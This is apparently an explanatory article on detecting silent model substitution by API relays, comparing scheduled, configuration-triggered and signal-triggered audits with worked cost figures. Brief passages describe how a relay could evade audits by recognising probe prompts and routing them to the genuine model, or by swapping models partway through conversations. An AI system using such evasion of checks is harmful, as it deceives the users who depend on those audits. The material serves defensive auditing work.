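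A change audit shouldn't raise an alarm over routing that was already in place when the user recorded the baseline. If the developer later redirects more requests to another model, the audit may detect a real change even though Fable 5 itself is the same. Harmless probes, such as factual questions about chemistry, could miss that change or trigger the redirection themselves, depending on what the safeguards react to, so the user should include some requests from their own work.

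## What the three triggers cost and catch over the same year

A hypothetical company uses 20 endpoints for a year. Most of the numbers in this example come from earlier ones. The model behind each endpoint changes silently 0.86 times a year, the rate in the log-probability study, so there are 17.2 silent swaps. Some changes in that study were probably harmless, but here they all count as swaps. Each endpoint also gets a new address or key four times a year, for a total of 80 changes. A quarter of these lead to the wrong model, the lowest rate in the field studies of relays. That adds 20 swaps and brings the total to 37.2.

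Each swap lasts 28 days unless the company finds it, and never overlaps with another swap or with the next change of address or key. Every audit compares the endpoint with fresh answers from a trusted source. It detects a swap 80% of the time and wrongly flags an unchanged endpoint 1% of the time, and its result doesn't depend on earlier results. An audit costs $1.34 at KBF's price for GPT-6 Astra, including the fresh official answers.

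The company also watches five signals. Each fires on 5% of days without a swap and on 20% of days during one, as with the weaker swap in the earlier example.

The number of swapped days, meaning days on which an endpoint does real work with a swapped model, is a better measure than the average delay alone, because a rule may find a few swaps quickly and miss the rest. With no audits, there would be 37.2 × 28 = 1,042 swapped days.

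### The worked year

A weekly schedule needs 20 × 52 = 1,040 audits. Four audits fall within each swap, so the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The company finds almost every swap, after 5.2 days on average, for a total of 195 swapped days. About 990 audits run while nothing is wrong, and 1% of those produce a false finding.

The configuration trigger starts 80 audits. The company holds its traffic until each audit passes, so the 16 swaps that the audits detect never affect real work. The audits miss another four swaps, and none runs during the 17.2 silent swaps. Those 21.2 undetected swaps last 28 days each, for a total of 594 swapped days.

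The two-signal rule is checked daily on 20 endpoints, or 7,300 times a year. With a false alarm rate of 2.26% per check, it triggers 165 audits a year when no swap has occurred. During a swap, the rule fires on 26% of days and the resulting audit detects the swap 80% of the time, so the daily chance of detection is 0.21 and the average delay is 1/0.21 = 4.8 days. Finding a swap takes 1.25 audits on average, which adds about 46 audits a year.

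| Rule | Audits | Cost | False findings | Average delay for swaps found | Swaps never caught | Swapped days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekly schedule | 1,040 | $1,394 | 10 | 5.2 days | 0.1 | 195 |
| Configuration trigger | 80 | $107 | 0.6 | None | 21.2 | 594 |
| Two signals | 211 | $283 | 1.7 | 4.8 days | 0.1 | 177 |
| Any one signal | About 1,700 | $2,280 | 17 | 1.9 days | 0 | 69 |

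The two-signal rule does best here for the number of audits it needs. It leaves slightly fewer swapped days than the weekly schedule, with a fifth of the audits. But its result depends on how strongly swaps affect the signals, and the 20% is the least certain number in the example.

The benefit of the configuration trigger depends just as heavily on the share of changes that cause a swap. If most of the 80 changes are routine key replacements and only four lead to the wrong model, the trigger prevents about three swaps a year instead of 16.

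### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the number of swapped days after each change.

| Changed assumption | Weekly schedule | Configuration trigger | Two signals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 195 | 594 | 177 |
| Scheduled audits run every 28 days | 625 | 594 | 177 |
| No signal responds to the swap | 195 | 594 | 823 |
| Signals respond all together or not at all | 195 | 594 | 231 |
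| Swaps affect 10% of requests | 526 | 857 | 824 |

A schedule of one audit every 28 days has only one chance to detect each swap. It misses 7.4 of them and takes 14 days on average to find the others. Its 260 audits are slightly less effective than the configuration trigger's 80, so a company that wants to spend less on scheduled audits should look for a cheaper test before lengthening the interval.

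The two-signal rule performs worst when the substitute matches the original in speed, response length and refusal rate. It still catches 40% of these swaps by chance, because its 165 false alarms trigger audits at random times, about one per endpoint every 44 days.

Correlated signals do less damage. If an overloaded relay trips two signals on another 3% of days, false starts rise from 165 to about 385. The extra audits cost about $295 and produce two more false findings. If a swap moves either all five signals or none, the rule fires on 20% of days instead of 26%, and the delay rises to 6.2 days.

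A partial substitution hurts every rule. The table assumes a power of 0.33, which *API-TAIL* measured for a close relative of the claimed model with a 10% share, 200 requests and short answers. That is a hard case, since the audit's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings tested. The weekly schedule gains ground on the other rules because it gets four attempts, although it still misses 7.5 swaps. The two-signal rule is worse off because its signals barely move. (A swapped day also does less harm here, since nine in ten answers are genuine.)

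For this kind of swap, the company would do better with larger audits. An audit of 400 requests had a power of 0.62. Running one every two weeks uses as many requests as the weekly audit but cuts the swapped days from 526 to 496. The number of requests needed also depends on the share substituted. When Zhang and colleagues tested their IRIS audit on commercial models, the audit needed about 8 requests for a typical pair of models to distinguish honest service from a 40% substitution, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. Those figures exclude pairs that were too similar to tell apart.

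If an audit costs 100 times more, the number of swapped days stays the same, but the weekly schedule costs $139,000, the two-signal rule $28,000 and the configuration trigger $11,000. The schedule runs 960 more audits than the configuration trigger and prevents 399 more swapped days. Those extra audits are worthwhile if a swapped day costs the company more than $3.22 at the original audit price, or more than $322 at the higher one. For the two-signal rule, the thresholds are 42 cents and $42, so expensive audits favour it, provided the signals work.

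### The combined policy

Each rule fails in different circumstances, so a company can cover most of the gaps by using all three:

- Run a cheap change audit at one random time in each week.
- Run an identity audit before any traffic moves to a new address or key, and repeat it in each of the next four weeks.
- Run an early audit when two signals coincide, or when one of the exceptions occurs, such as a jump of thousands of unexplained tokens.

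Repeating the identity audit after a move matters because a swap that the first one misses becomes part of the baseline, and later change audits can't detect it. For the same reason, any early audit in those four weeks should be an identity audit.

In the worked year, the identity audit stops 16 swaps before the swapped models do any work. The weekly audit and the signals both apply to the remaining 21.2, which last 2.8 days on average. That leaves about 60 swapped days, a third as many as under the best single rule within budget. If no signal responds, the total rises to 104, compared with 823 for the two-signal rule alone. With 10% substitutions, it is 365.

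The policy runs about 1,300 audits, but most are cheap. The random-choice test by Miao and colleagues costs at most five cents, and using it brings the year's total to about $650, less than half the cost of weekly identity audits. This assumes the test also has a power of 0.8, which it may not have against a close relative of the claimed model.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which their log-probability test runs often and its alerts lead to a more thorough investigation. This also suits a company whose full audits are expensive, since it can reserve them for new addresses and suspected changes.

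The calculation leaves out the possibility that a relay could recognise the cheap tests and send them to the genuine model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a simple text classifier to pick out audit probes among ordinary requests. It recognised 98% of most kinds of probe, including random-number questions, and mistook 1% of real requests for probes. It recognised none of the KBF-style factual questions at first, and 40% after it was given one example. The identity audits should therefore use fresh factual questions, and the company shouldn't rely on random-choice prompts alone to audit a relay it distrusts.

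### After a positive result

The software should first repeat the audit with new questions, through the same key and price group. The combined policy produces about 12 false findings a year. If errors are independent, a repeat reduces that to about one every eight years. The repeat should be larger than the first audit so that the software doesn't dismiss too many real swaps.

At the same time, the software should send the same questions to the official model. In one run, Tian collected the reference answers two to four days after the answers under test, and the audit rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. Tian recommends collecting both within the same minute and starting again if the provider updates its model during the audit. If the official model's answers have also changed, the developer probably updated the model. If only the relay's answers have changed, the relay or one of its suppliers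 is the more likely cause.

When unusual signals triggered the alarm, the company also needs to know whether its own traffic changed. Li similarly had to distinguish changes in a product from changes in the model that graded it. Li's monitor attributed the alarm to the grader if the fixed test items also raised an alarm, even somewhat later. With a stricter grader, the monitor reached the wrong verdict in 29 of 120 runs when the waiting period was 50 items, and in 10 of 120 when it was 300. A company whose first audit passes should likewise wait for the next one or two audits before concluding that its customers' questions have changed.

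The next step is to estimate how much traffic the swap affects. IRIS does this by counting tells, the answers that the claimed model would rarely give. If a share f of the answers are tells, the estimated share of swapped requests is

(f − a) / (q − a),

where a is the rate of tells from the claimed model and q is the rate from the substitute. If 14% of answers are tells, and the rates are 2% for the claimed model and 62% for the substitute, the relay is swapping about 20% of requests. The estimate was typically within four percentage points when IRIS already had samples of the substitute. If the substitute is unknown, setting q to 1 gives a minimum, in this case 12%.

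Once the repeat has failed, a person should get one message with the endpoint, the key's group, the date of the last pass, both sets of answers and the estimated share. That person can ask the provider for an explanation, though providers don't always give one.

A new endpoint that fails the audit shouldn't receive any traffic. If an endpoint already in use fails, software can safely move important requests to a standby that has passed its own identity audit, because a person can easily reverse the move. Less important work can continue while someone investigates. The company should also recheck important answers produced since the last pass, usually a week's worth or less.

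The company should renew the baseline only after someone has accepted the change, and should keep the old one. Some tests also need new prompts. Leshin and colleagues note that B3IT's border inputs may stop working after a change, because the model may no longer give the same tokens nearly equal probability. Finding new border inputs and recording the model's answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint in Chauvin and colleagues' study.

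### Swaps in the middle of a conversation

Sometimes the signals stay abnormal in long conversations, but every audit passes. One possible explanation is that the relay uses the genuine model for the first few turns and a cheaper one for the rest, so short probes would reach only the genuine model. This would still save the relay a lot of money, because each request resends the whole conversation so far. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns contained 79% of the input tokens, and switching models after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

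A model substituted partway through a conversation is also harder to recognise because it imitates the style of the earlier answers. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%. Asking random-number questions inside the conversation doesn't solve the problem if the reference answers come from new conversations. A long conversation changes the genuine model's answers too, so the audit wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long sessions when it used such a reference.

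Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official model four times and ranks the relay's answer among the four official ones by how much it resembles the claimed model. The rank is

u = (number of official answers that resemble it less + V) / 5,

where V is a random number between 0 and 1 (the full formula also handles ties). If the relay is honest, all five answers come from the same model, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The relay's answer will come last one time in five by chance, and a single turn therefore proves little. Over four turns, the test adds up

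−2 · Σ ln u

and flags the relay if the total exceeds 15.5, which happens by chance in 5% of honest sessions. If u is 0.1 on all four turns, the total is 18.4 and the relay fails.

On two closed models, LINEUP detected 81% of sessions with a substitute model and wrongly flagged 5.6% of sessions without one. It needs 16 calls to the official API, which cost about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 12 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol. It is a good follow-up for unexplained signals, but only for users who have access to the official API, and it sends their real conversations to a second company.

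### One developer, a company and a research team

A developer with one endpoint can leave out most of the signals. Someone who sends 20 requests a day has too few refusals or format errors to set a useful daily threshold, but can still watch for a wrong model name or a jump in token counts. Weekly change audits, plus identity audits after four changes of address or key, would cost less than $30 a year, even for the most expensive model in the KBF tests. Even a developer who never changes relay should run an identity audit every month or two, if a reference is available.

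A company with many endpoints can shorten the wait after a key change by preparing its audits in advance. Zhang and colleagues recommend building the audit plan in the background and refreshing it periodically, so that only the audit itself runs on demand. The company should also group alarms by relay. If ten endpoints at one relay fail on the same afternoon, they probably share a cause, and one person should investigate them as a single incident.

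For a research team, even a harmless hardware change can alter results. The team should run an identity audit before an experiment starts, then a sensitive change audit before and after each batch of requests. Mixing probes into the batch helps catch a swap that begins and ends between the two audits. The team should also alternate between the conditions it is comparing. If it runs all of condition A on Monday and all of condition B on Thursday, a swap on Wednesday will look like an effect of the experiment. Publishing the dated probe answers with the results would let others check whether the model had changed.

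### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare these three triggers on the same API traffic. The closest evidence comes from research on when to retrain a machine-learning model as its data change.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining at fixed times, after the error rate passed a threshold, and after a statistical detector found a change. Each method had the same data and a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows accuracy after the data changed, for models that learned nothing between retrainings.

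| Kind of change | Fixed times | Error threshold | Statistical detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% |

Fixed times clearly worked best for sudden and gradual changes, but the difference for recurring changes could be due to chance. The error threshold used 66% to 77% of its budget responding to noise before the data had changed. The detector often left its budget unused when the change was gradual.

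This supports keeping a schedule, but retraining is only loosely comparable to auditing. Retraining repairs the model even if nobody knows what went wrong, while an audit only provides information. Dasari's budgets were also very tight, but a few hundred wasted audits hardly matter at five cents each.

Other results are less favourable to fixed schedules. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the periodic method retrained three times when nothing had changed, while the triggered method never did. But the triggered method reacted late when the change did real damage. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found that the two approaches gave comparable accuracy.

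Li's experiment is closer to model auditing because it compared steady and evidence-triggered checks of a language-model product. Checking 20% of items at a steady rate cost 33% as much as checking everything and missed half of the declines in quality. The triggered method checked at least 10% of items, increasing the rate when evidence accumulated. It cost 28% as much as checking everything and missed 53% of the declines. It was also slightly slower to find the declines it caught, taking 706 items compared with about 660 for the steady method. Neither method was clearly better.

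Dasari lists a periodic minimum with additional triggered retraining as future work, so the combined approach lacks a direct test in that field too.

To compare API triggers, researchers could send realistic traffic to 50 endpoints for six months, log every signal and every change of address or key, and audit each endpoint four times a day. They could then apply each rule to the records, counting only the audits it would have started. The experiment would take about 36,000 audits, which would cost at most $1,800 with the random-choice test or $48,000 with KBF and fresh references.

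Some of the endpoints should run through a relay that the researchers control, so that they know the true date of each swap. They could plant 100 swaps at random times, including some that are brief, gradual or partial, and some that use close relatives of the claimed model. If a rule detected half of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ten percentage points. A separate team should set the signal thresholds during the first month without knowing when the swaps will come. Otherwise, the researchers could tune the two-signal rule to the swaps used to test it.
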